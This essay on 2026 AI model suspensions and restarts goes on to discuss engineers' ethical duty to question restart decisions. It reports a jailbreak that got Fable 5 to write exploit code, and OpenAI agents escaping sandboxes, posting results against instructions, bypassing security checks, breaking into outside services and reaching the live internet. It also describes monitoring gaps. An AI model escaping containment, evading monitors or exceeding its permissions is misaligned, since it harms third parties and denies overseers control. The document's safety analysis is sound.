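Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government placed both models under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them inside or outside the United States. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

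The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic spent about two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government, Amazon and others.

Anthropic's first finding was, in effect, that the danger had been small. Less capable models, among them Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, not to any of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart.

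If that is right, the stop prevented very little harm, which counts in favour of a quick return. But the safeguards still failed to block behaviour they were supposed to block. Anthropic replies that it deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. In its view, the Amazon technique got requests within that margin past the classifiers, but not the dangerous requests the margin is meant to guard against. An engineer could accept all this and still want to know whether a variation on the technique would get the dangerous requests through.

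Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says that in the few that get through, the model may give information too sparse to help an attacker. Anthropic does not state how many attempts the figure is based on. By the rule of three, supporting a claim of 99% would take about 300 attempts with no misses, and more if there were some. The figure also covers only one known technique. An engineer can infer from it that this repair probably works, but very little about techniques that nobody has reported.

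The government's testing was broader, with researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, testing the old safeguards as well as the new ones. By Anthropic's summary, the researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were already that strong, the researchers' opinion supports the view that the stop was unnecessary at least as much as it supports the repair. Anthropic added that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, although expert researchers were still looking.

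Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. From 26 June, the government allowed a small group of American organisations it was willing to trust to use the model again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back to users worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

The repair made Fable 5 less useful to legitimate users, because the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable 5 already had a much larger safety margin than any earlier Anthropic model. When Anthropic blocks a request, it notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8, so the user usually gets an answer, though from a weaker model. An engineer might object to the restoration on these users' behalf. If Anthropic was right that the reported behaviour was harmless, it made the product worse for many people in order to block something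 that other models do freely.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, which as worded could include Anthropic's own engineers. Anthropic's account does not mention them, or what any employee thought of the suspension or the return. If the order did bar some safeguards staff from using the model, they would have had to judge the repair without it.

Anthropic concluded that governments have no agreed standard for when a jailbreak justifies stopping a system, because the industry has no agreed way to grade jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it is drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker would still have to do, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure, since weaker models could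 do the same. That makes the scale convenient for Anthropic, but Amazon's part in drafting it is some reassurance, because Amazon's researchers reported the problem.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI had stopped and restored one of its models before the Hugging Face break-in made its pauses widely known. The model could work for very long periods without supervision, and it had disproved a geometry conjecture posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI gave some of its staff limited access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that they then saw failures the company's tests had not captured. Unlike earlier models, which tended to give up when they met a restriction, this one often kept trying.

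During one evaluation, the model got out of its sandbox and posted a result to a public website, although its instructions were to post only to OpenAI's Slack. In another task, it worked around a security check while trying to obtain other systems' private solutions. OpenAI paused access to the model and trained it to keep track of its instructions over long sessions. The company also built a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, because a sequence can be unacceptable even when each step looks acceptable, and wrote new tests based on the failures it had seen.

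OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The monitor caught many more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI rated the ones it missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model explored its user's other computing resources without a good reason, and tried but failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command that would have shut down every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it ran. The low rating seems generous for this second case, since luck had a lot to do with the outcome.

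These tests share the weakness of all tests built around a known fault. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replay may not reproduce the original misbehaviour. If the misbehaviour does not recur, the safeguards could have worked, or the model could have done something else by chance. However, OpenAI found that better results on tests drawn from real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, which is some evidence that the model's faults were related. OpenAI does not give the size of the effect or the number of replays.

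OpenAI restored limited internal access several weeks before it described the episode on 20 July 2026, and by then it had observed no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Access stayed narrow and monitored, which partly makes up for the thin testing, because a small restoration can produce evidence for deciding on a larger one. But when the monitor pauses a session, the employee who was using the model decides whether the alarm was false, even though she is the person who most wants the work to continue. She may make this kind of small restart decision several times a day.

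### The August pause

In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into other companies' computers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they broke into four unnamed services besides Hugging Face. OpenAI had not fully monitored this part of its work. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest activities, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. The repairs to the long-horizon model had given staff better control of one kind of use while a serious failure was developing in another.

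OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It isolated the computers that run untrusted code more strictly from the internet and its other systems. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, so the company had a commercial reason to do less of it.

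When OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, smaller-scale training had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August and disclosed the restart on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It said that the new safety and security requirements were in place and that some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. Outsiders therefore knew the general requirements before the restart, and learned four days after it that OpenAI considered them met. OpenAI did not publish test results for the training environment with that announcement.

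It did publish results for Astra, the model it was about to release. One test used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the July incident had occurred, and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. In another test, a reviewing system refused to allow an action by Astra, and Astra never tried to get round the refusal.

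The difference from the older model is large and unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI does not state how many tests it ran, so readers cannot work out what failure rate "never" might conceal. A hundred clean tests would be consistent with a true failure rate of 3%, and a thousand with 0.3%. The tests also closely resembled the July incident. On 9 September, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It told readers to weigh the results alongside the remaining failures, the limits of its monitoring, and its findings on whether models notice that they are being tested.

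These results are also hard to use to justify the restart, because the run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August was for future versions of Astra, and training changes a model. Good behaviour in the current version is encouraging, but an engineer deciding whether to restart the run would mainly want to know whether the environment could contain a version that behaved worse.

### The September escape and the October restart

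Just over three weeks after the August restart, a model got out again. An agent in a training run, which was supposed to have no access to the live internet, found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, while Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's incident report, gives 20 September. The later date is correct, because OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and counted 11 days from the start of the pause. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, published on 26 September, also places the incident "just last weekend", and 20 September was a Sunday. The earlier date probably lost a zero in copying.

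The incident did little direct harm, but it disproved part of the argument for running the system. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false. Monitoring did alert a human reviewer, but the run failed to stop automatically, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop it. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert. Kahn reports that the security upgrades OpenAI had made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

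OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming, staff had to confirm that they had closed the gap and do more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model that had escaped, even though the training process had correctly penalised the behaviour. It restarted the rest of its training programme in October.

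The testing that followed went well beyond the known fault. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used its strongest models to attack the boundaries of its own research systems. According to results quoted in the Tribune, the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training and internal use on 1 October. It announced the restart on 23 October.

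A search that finds many faults is hard to interpret, because each repair makes the system safer but a long list suggests that more faults remain. Engineers can estimate how many remain by having two teams search independently and comparing their lists. If one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's faults. It has probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. The teams have found 25 different faults between them, so about five remain. This estimate is too low if some faults are especially hard to find, or if the teams search in similar ways. Agents that run on the same model may well search in similar ways, so several teams of them could report nearly the same faults and still miss the same others.

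In the statement that The Tribune quotes, OpenAI said its tests had found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. This is a careful claim, weaker than saying that agents could not get out, because it allows for routes that take effort and routes that the monitors would detect. OpenAI was relying on several layers of protection, which is reasonable if the monitors work and people act on the alerts quickly, but on 20 September people had taken hours to act.

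The pause also helped protect people who have nothing to do with OpenAI, a benefit the company could not have counted on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI reported the flaw. Estimates of the harm a delay does tend to leave out discoveries like this one.

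### What outsiders could check

On 22 October, the day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI safety, published findings from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems that they had carried out earlier in the year. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them that it had since repaired everything that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs.

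The finding is relevant to the October restart because OpenAI's assurance depended on agents being unable to hide from its monitors. But the review did not test the restart, and the public learned of the review three weeks after training had resumed. Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune mentions any outside body that examined the October repairs before OpenAI resumed training.

| Restart | Main evidence | Who saw it, and when |
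|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 1 July | New classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases; government tests of old and new safeguards | The government before the return; the public the day before |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, some weeks before 20 July | Replays of a small set of earlier failures | The public, weeks afterwards |
| OpenAI's largest training run, 28 August | New security and monitoring requirements, which OpenAI judged it had met | The public saw the requirements ten days before, and the judgement four days after |
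| OpenAI's frontier training and internal use, 1 October | Repairs after a large red-teaming campaign | The public saw the conditions in late September, and the findings 22 days after the restart |

Fable 5 was the only case in which an outside body with its own testers examined the repair before the system was switched back on, and it did so because the government had ordered the stop and Anthropic could not proceed without it. The process took less than three weeks, so outside testing need not keep a system off for months. A company might object that its training systems are harder to open up than a finished product, and that publishing unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to delay publication, but the company can still show the evidence in confidence to an outside reviewer. METR and Redwood had already been inside OpenAI's systems that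 year.

Outsiders would also want to know the extent of the original failure. OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activity after the July incident. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, whereas Fortune had counted five services in August. The two figures may not measure the same thing, but the review was still under way when OpenAI restarted its largest run. Before 28 August, an engineer could reasonably have asked whether the company knew enough about what its agents had done to be sure it had repaired the right things.

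She could also have asked about the wording of the September conditions. OpenAI promised to confirm that it had closed the gap, which somebody can check. It also promised to do more red-teaming, but a company can keep that promise whatever the red team finds. A stricter condition would have required a result, for example that a team with no part in the repairs had searched for a set period and found no way out that went undetected.

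## Whether engineers have a duty to question the decision

Engineers had written duties to the public long before frontier models existed. *Ethics & Professional Responsibility*, a textbook, describes the public's welfare as the core moral commitment of engineers and computer scientists, one that demands more of them than law or ordinary morality does. Professional societies set out the details in codes of ethics. None of the main codes has a rule about switching a system back on, but several of their general rules apply to that decision.

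### What the professional codes require

The current code of the National Society of Professional Engineers in the United States, dated July 2019, requires members to hold the safety, health and welfare of the public "paramount", above their employer's interests. If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she must notify her employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". She must not complete or sign plans that fall short of engineering standards. If her employer insists, she must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

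These rules are easier to apply to a bridge than to a frontier model. An engineer worried about a bridge can look up its design standard and call the local building department. AI companies largely write their own standards for restarting a system, and it is often unclear which outside authority an engineer should contact.

The code of IEEE, an association of electrical and computer engineers, sets a lower threshold for disclosure. Members agree to disclose promptly any factors that "might endanger the public or the environment", whether or not anyone has overruled them. The code does not specify whom they should tell. Members also agree to offer honest criticism of technical work, to make realistic claims based on data, and not to retaliate against people who report violations. Other American societies, including the International Society of Automation, impose similar duties, according to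 NCEES's *U.S. Codes of Ethics handout 2019* (2019).

The professional code closest to AI, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2018), requires computing professionals to report any signs of risk that might result in harm. If leaders do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle", but misguided reports can also do harm, so people should assess the risk carefully first. The code calls for "extraordinary care" with machine learning. It says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should reassess them often as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. A serious incident is good evidence that earlier predictions were unreliable, so this rule supports a fresh assessment before a restart. The companies' own frameworks do not clearly require one.

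Few AI engineers have much to fear from breaking these rules. An American state can revoke an engineer's licence, but nobody needs a licence to train or restart a frontier model, and most AI engineers do not have one. ACM addresses its code to everyone in computing but can sanction only its members. In Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), Don Gotterbarn, who led the revision of the code, says ACM disciplined or expelled some members under the previous version, but "It didn't happen a lot". ACM now mainly wants to talk to the people concerned and help them repair any harm. IEEE accepts complaints only about its own business, and refers members who are worried about their employers to their own lawyers or to the employers.

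The codes can still help an engineer raise concerns, since a manager will find a published standard harder to dismiss than one employee's unease. But an engineer who never joined any of these societies may reasonably ask why their rules should bind her, so a duty to question a restart needs a justification that does not depend on membership.

### The argument for a duty to speak

The argument has four premises:

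1. The engineer knows something about the system that the people deciding may not know.
2. Her work contributes to what happens if the system comes back.
3. The harm that could follow is grave.
4. By speaking she can affect the decision, at modest cost.

The argument that an engineer ought to speak up relies on an unstated principle that people should help to prevent grave harm when they can do so with little sacrifice, which few people would deny. Her work on the system strengthens the duty, because people are usually more responsible for harm they help to cause than for harm they fail to prevent.

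An engineer can seldom be sure what the deciders know, but she doesn't have to be sure before reporting a fault. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group works from two reports, and it may never learn of a fault that neither report mentions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 90% chance that the group already knows about the fault. If it doesn't, there is a 20% chance that hearing about the fault will change the decision and avoid a loss of 500 units. Telling the group is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 10 units on average. If the message takes up other people's time worth 1 unit, she should send it, even though the group probably already knows.

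Contribution is a matter of degree. The person who starts the training run contributes directly, as does an evaluator whose results the company cites, while someone who maintains the payroll system contributes almost nothing. If an engineer refused, a colleague might do the same work, but whether that matters is a separate question. Her information may be harder to replace than her labour, because she could be the only person who has noticed a fault.

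The premise about grave harm should require more than a bare possibility. Almost any frontier model could conceivably do something terrible, so engineers would otherwise have to object to everything. An engineer should be able to describe how the fault would lead to the harm. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, anyone could do that for a badly isolated test environment. It would have been harder for Claude Fable 5. If Anthropic was right that much weaker models could do the same, an engineer who opposed its return because of the Amazon technique had little harm to point to. But she would not have to show that harm was likely, since even a small chance of a hidden fault can justify a delay.

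The argument's main limit is how much an engineer can lose by speaking up. Asking a colleague a question takes a few minutes, but going to the press can end a career. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that employers and governments have demoted, fired and even imprisoned whistleblowers, and asks whether disclosure should count as supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. Speaking up may also achieve little, since a chief executive who has already decided may ignore an engineer's question. The argument is therefore strong for speaking inside the company but much weaker for speaking outside it.

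### Objections

One objection is that the engineer knows too little. She may understand one classifier thoroughly but the rest of the system only roughly. Professional codes tell engineers to work only within their competence, and an engineer who declares a whole restart unsafe because of one component may be going well beyond hers. But she can report a fact from her own field, such as "My classifier has never been tested on requests in this format," without drawing that conclusion. She also needs no special knowledge to ask whether anyone has covered that gap. Committees of generalists depend on specialists for such facts.

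A deeper objection concerns the division of labour between engineers and managers. In 1981, the philosopher Richard De George considered the engineers who had worked on the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. Critics accused Ford of leaving out a cheap part that would have reduced the danger. De George argued that the engineers had a duty to do their work well and report safety concerns to management, but not to take the matter to the public. He held that managers had to decide how much safety a car should have and at what price, within limits the government set on the public's behalf, because this was not an engineering question.

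In an AI company, the equivalent question is how much risk of another escape is acceptable. Engineers have no special authority to answer it, and nobody elected them to. A lawyer or a teacher has as much right as an engineer to judge that a 1 in 200 risk is too high.

This is a good argument against letting engineers decide, but it does little to justify their silence. De George expects them to report what they know, because managers cannot weigh a danger that nobody has told them about. Value judgements are also hard to keep out of the engineers' part of the work. An evaluator who sets the pass mark at 99% has partly decided how much failure is tolerable, and unless she explains this, managers may think her choice was purely technical. De George also gives the government a share of the work, but among the restarts already compared, only Fable 5's had a government check. If no official is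 looking after the public's interests, engineers have more reason to mention them, but this does not give engineers any more right to make the decision.

*Ethics and the organizational person* (1991), which reviews the dispute over De George, argues that engineers have the same ethical responsibilities as any other employee in the relevant position. If so, an accountant who found the same fault would have the same duty to speak up. The lack of a licence would also matter less, because the duty would come from what a person knows and does rather than from belonging to a profession.

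In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described another difficulty, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in different ways, that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. OpenAI's escape of 20 September 2026 had the same structure. The network restrictions had a gap, an automatic stop failed, and a procedure left a human reviewer unsure whether to end the run. Different people may have been responsible for each failure, and each could truthfully say that the other failures had mattered more.

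Thompson held individuals responsible for their own contributions to what a group does, provided they could have known what they were doing and could have acted otherwise. He rejected the views that the person at the top bears all the responsibility and that only the group as a whole does. On this view, if two engineers ignore the same alarm, each is responsible for ignoring it, and the other's failure does not reduce that responsibility.

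Sharing responsibility among many engineers also makes silence more likely. Suppose five engineers notice a fault, and each has a 30% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.7^5, or about 17%. But if they all keep quiet for the same reason, such as assuming the team leader has already reported it, the chance could be as high as 70%. An engineer who assumes that somebody else has reported the fault should check, which usually takes one message.

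The last objection is that delay harms people too. ACM tells leaders to take care when they withdraw features people still depend on. An engineer who speaks only for the people a restart might harm could wrong those who need the system. This is true, but it affects what she should say more than whether she should speak. If she knows that a clinic has lost a tool its staff relied on, she should report that as well. A colleague who thinks the suspension was a mistake has the same duty to speak. If she wants a delay, she should say who would be worse off and look for a smaller step, such as restoring the system for some users first.

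### Asking, objecting, refusing and disclosing

"Speaking up" can mean any of four acts. Each usually demands more of the engineer and disrupts other people's work more than the one before, so she needs better grounds for it.

The least demanding way for an engineer to question a restart is to ask for the information that would settle her doubt, such as which configurations the team tested and who checked the repair. She can do this without believing the restart is wrong. At OpenAI, where any employee can request a summary of the test results, an engineer has little excuse for not asking.

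Objecting means telling someone who can change the decision that it is mistaken, and why. The engineer needs a reason that still holds after her questions have been answered, and she accepts the risk of being wrong in front of her colleagues. Under the NSPE code, an engineer who is overruled must notify others if life or property is in danger.

Refusing means declining to do part of the work, such as starting the run or signing a report. ACM makes a professional's own ethical judgement "the final guide" in deciding whether to work on an assignment. Its *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* allows engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and passes appropriate tests. An engineer needs less justification to withhold approval than to withhold labour, because signing a statement she does not believe would be dishonest whatever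 happened afterwards. She could decline to certify a system as safe and still help her colleagues restart it as carefully as possible.

Disclosing outside the company is the hardest of the four to justify, because it conflicts with confidentiality. NSPE's code forbids members to reveal an employer's information without consent unless the law or the code authorises it. *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering* notes that engineering codes generally rank public safety above confidentiality. ACM's code makes an exception to confidentiality for evidence that someone has broken the law, an organisation's rules or the code itself, but only for disclosure to "appropriate authorities", which fits a regulator better than a newspaper. The code also requires people to avoid harm, so a company that knowingly ignored a serious danger might breach it, which could make the exception quite wide. The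 law may not protect every disclosure the codes allow.

Even NSPE's ethics board has been cautious about calling disclosure a duty. In one case, an engineer complained of unsatisfactory plans and unjustified spending of public money on defence work, but alleged no danger to health or safety. The board thought it would be too narrow to dismiss the case for that reason, because the code also protects public welfare. Still, it left the decision to press the matter further to the engineer's conscience.

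### When disclosure becomes a duty

In *DeGeorge's Conditions*, Lee quotes De George's rule of thumb for whistleblowing. Engineers may go public about a product's safety if the product will do serious and considerable harm, they have told their superiors, and they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors. They are obliged to go public only if they also have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. According to CIO Wiki, De George also considers how disclosure would affect the whistleblower.

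An engineer at an AI company would rarely meet all five conditions. De George writes of harm that a product "will" do, but the engineer usually fears harm that it might do. Security rules keep many documents from her, and a training run can start before she reaches the board. Requiring documents would also let a company free its engineers from any duty to disclose by restricting what they can read.

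Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, calls this kind of view the standard theory and argues that the facts about whistleblowers contradict it. Under the theory, people owe others disclosure when the burden on them is reasonable, yet whistleblowers often suffer badly. The theory also requires serious harm, though many whistleblowers expose fraud or concealment that physically injures nobody. Finally, it calls for evidence that disclosure will work, but disclosure often fails.

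Davis bases the duty on complicity, or moral responsibility for a wrong one has helped others do. On his account, a voluntary member of an organisation must reveal what she has learned through her work if she believes, justifiably and correctly, that the organisation is engaged in serious moral wrongdoing and that her work will contribute to it unless she does. He tests the theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the launch of the space shuttle Challenger and later testified to the commission that investigated its loss. Boisjoly's testimony came too late to save the crew, so it is hard to explain as a way of preventing that harm, but Davis can explain it as a refusal to help falsify the record.

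The two theories differ most clearly in cases like these:

| Situation | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer has proof of a deadly fault in a project she has no part in, and publicity would stop it | She must disclose once she has exhausted internal channels | Complicity gives her no duty |
| Her own work contributes to a serious wrong, but publicity would not prevent the harm | She has no duty | She must disclose |
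| Her company uses her results to mislead a regulator, and nobody is likely to be hurt | She has no duty | She must disclose if the deception is a serious wrong |
| She and her managers honestly disagree about whether a repair is good enough | She has no duty without convincing documents | She has no duty unless the restart is itself a serious wrong |

Neither theory gives a satisfactory answer in every case. On its own, the complicity theory implies that an engineer could stay silent about a deadly fault if she had never worked on it. The harm-prevention theory implies that she could let her company use her results to deceive a regulator if nobody was likely to be hurt. Both conclusions seem strange, and the simplest way to avoid them is to accept that preventing harm and avoiding complicity are separate reasons, either of which can sometimes create a duty.

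The theories agree about honest disagreement, which is probably the most common situation before a restart. An engineer who only doubts that the decision is right does not yet have the evidence De George requires or the justified belief in serious wrongdoing that Davis requires, so she has no duty to go public. Her doubt is still enough reason to ask questions, and the answers may give her grounds for doing more.

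### An evaluator on the night before a restart

The following case and its figures are invented, because no evaluator is on record as having faced this problem before one of the 2026 restarts. A company has suspended an AI agent that got out through a gap in its network barrier. Engineers have repaired the barrier, and all 400 of an evaluator's attempts to get past it have failed. It is six in the evening, and the restart is due at nine the next morning. The evaluator's manager wants her to sign a report concluding that the system is ready.

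She notices in the restart plan that the agent will run on a different group of computers, where it can write to a server from which other teams download software. If the agent put a harmful file on that server, its code could reach her colleagues' machines without having to get past the barrier. By the rule of three, her 400 clean tests suggest that the barrier fails less than about 0.75% of the time, but they didn't cover the server.

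She should first ask the people who run the server whether somebody has tested this route. They may be able to answer within ten minutes by sending her a log. If they don't, she should write to her manager and to whoever approves the restart. She should explain what she tested and what she didn't, how the agent could do harm, and what would satisfy her. She should also propose the smallest change that would deal with the problem, perhaps restarting the agent on time but without permission to write to the server.

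Her team could also run some tests overnight. If the agent would misuse the server in 10% of attempts, 60 tests would almost certainly reveal it, since the chance of seeing no misuse is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. If it would do so in 1% of attempts, 60 tests would miss it more often than not. So if the tests showed no misuse, the team could worry less about a common fault but still couldn't be very confident that there wasn't a rare one.

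Her manager may reply that every set of tests leaves something out, and that she had weeks to mention this. The first point is fair, and it is why she has to describe a particular route to harm. The second may be a fair criticism of her, but it doesn't affect whether the agent can reach the server. The manager can also ask whether a delay is worth it. In the earlier example, the benefit was 100 units and the harm was 1,500. With those figures, a day of tests that loses 2 units and catches half of such faults is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 2/(0.5 × 1,400), or about 0.3%, and she could well think it is.

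She can truthfully sign a statement that the barrier held in 400 attempts, but she should not sign the report's conclusion that the system is ready. The software engineering code calls for "appropriate tests", and she believes these were the wrong ones for the system as it will run in the morning.

Suppose the managers read her note, explain why they consider the risk small, and go ahead at nine. De George's conditions would not yet permit her to go public, let alone oblige her to, because she has not been to the board and a missing test falls well short of proof that the system will do serious harm. Davis's answer depends on what the company does next. If it describes the tests accurately, she has been overruled by people who were entitled to decide. If it tells a regulator that her 400 tests covered the whole system, it is using her work to deceive, and her case for disclosure becomes much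 stronger.

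## Pressures that keep engineers silent

An engineer with good grounds for objecting to a restart may still keep quiet because she fears for her job or expects nobody to listen. Other pressures affect her judgement, so that after a few months she no longer sees much to report.

### Fear and futility

Speaking up mostly benefits other people, while the speaker bears much of the disadvantage. In an earlier example, telling a safety group about a possible fault was worth 10 units on average to the public. An engineer who expected the message to hurt her chances of promotion might not send it, even if she stood to lose only 2 units, because none of the 10 would come to her. Even if her job is safe, she depends on her colleagues' good opinion to get interesting work, and if she raises three false alarms, they may ignore her fourth warning.

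Engineers who are not afraid to speak may still stay silent because they believe it is futile. The message's value of 10 units was based on a 20% chance that hearing of the fault would change the decision if the group did not know about it. If the engineer puts that chance at 2%, the message is worth only 1 unit, the same as the time it takes from other people. The belief also tends to confirm itself, because engineers who expect managers to ignore them do not object, and the managers then go ahead.

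In a 2000 paper on organisational silence, Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued that employees in some organisations come to believe that raising problems is dangerous and not worth the effort. They traced these shared beliefs partly to managers who fear criticism and see agreement as a sign of a healthy organisation. The paper is theoretical and has no sample.

In a 1999 study of 51 work teams at one manufacturing company, Amy Edmondson measured psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can safely take risks with one another, such as admitting a mistake. Teams with more psychological safety did more to learn from errors and feedback, and teams that did more of this learning tended to perform better. The study cannot show how far these findings apply to other companies.

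Ethical concerns seem to be common among software engineers. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, 123 of 217 respondents reported that their organisation's software raised ethical concerns. Of the 181 who answered a further question, 68 had been asked to work on software they considered unethical. These figures do not show how many of the 68 kept quiet. In a 2023 paper, David Widder and colleagues used 115 survey responses and 21 interviews to study what engineers do about their concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives limited what the engineers felt able to do. Neither study focused on companies that build frontier models.

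Deference to the group can hide a doubt that everyone shares. Suppose ten engineers have doubts about a restart. One would object alone, another would object after one person had, a third after two people had, and so on. If everyone is in the meeting, all ten end up objecting. If the first engineer is off sick, nobody objects and the team looks united to its managers. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used this kind of model in 1978 to explain why similar crowds can behave very differently.

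Something similar may have happened at the AI companies in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly criticised the industry. According to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times, one employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying." Within days, named researchers still working at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also spoke out.

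### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident, chaired by William Rogers, took testimony from the engineers who had opposed the launch and the managers who had approved it. Its report describes in detail how the engineers lost the argument against launching.

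Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the space shuttle. Morton Thiokol, a contractor, built them in segments and sealed each joint with two rubber O-rings. Ignition forced the joint slightly open, so the rings had to seal it within a fraction of a second. In tests in 1985, Thiokol squeezed a ring between metal plates and moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the engineers ended the test after ten minutes.

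The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). On the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and hot gas had got past the first ring in two of the joints. On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers met in Utah to discuss the forecast. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, asked them to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, because he wanted the decision to be an engineering one.

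That evening, Thiokol held a teleconference with the launch site and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters for NASA. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who specialised in the seals, explained why cold made them less reliable. Someone asked him to quantify his concern, and he said he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the damage on the cold flight had been much worse. Lund then presented Thiokol's recommendation not to launch below 53°F.

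George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled, but added that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, thought the data did not change the case for flying. He objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a launch, after 24 successful flights without one. According to several accounts, he asked whether Thiokol expected him to wait until April. He later accepted that he might have used some of those words.

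Joseph Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, asked for five minutes off the line, but the break lasted about half an hour. McDonald told the Presidential Commission that NASA had asked for a reassessment, but Mulloy denied directing one.

During the break, Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager present, said a management decision was necessary. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, went up to the managers and sketched the joint for them again, but stopped when he saw he was not getting through. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the damage and gave up too. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund and two other managers then made the decision without polling the engineers. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had said anything in favour of launching.

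At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. A Marshall manager, Stanley Reinartz, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody answered. McDonald kept arguing at the launch site until people there told him it was not his concern and that they would pass on his views.

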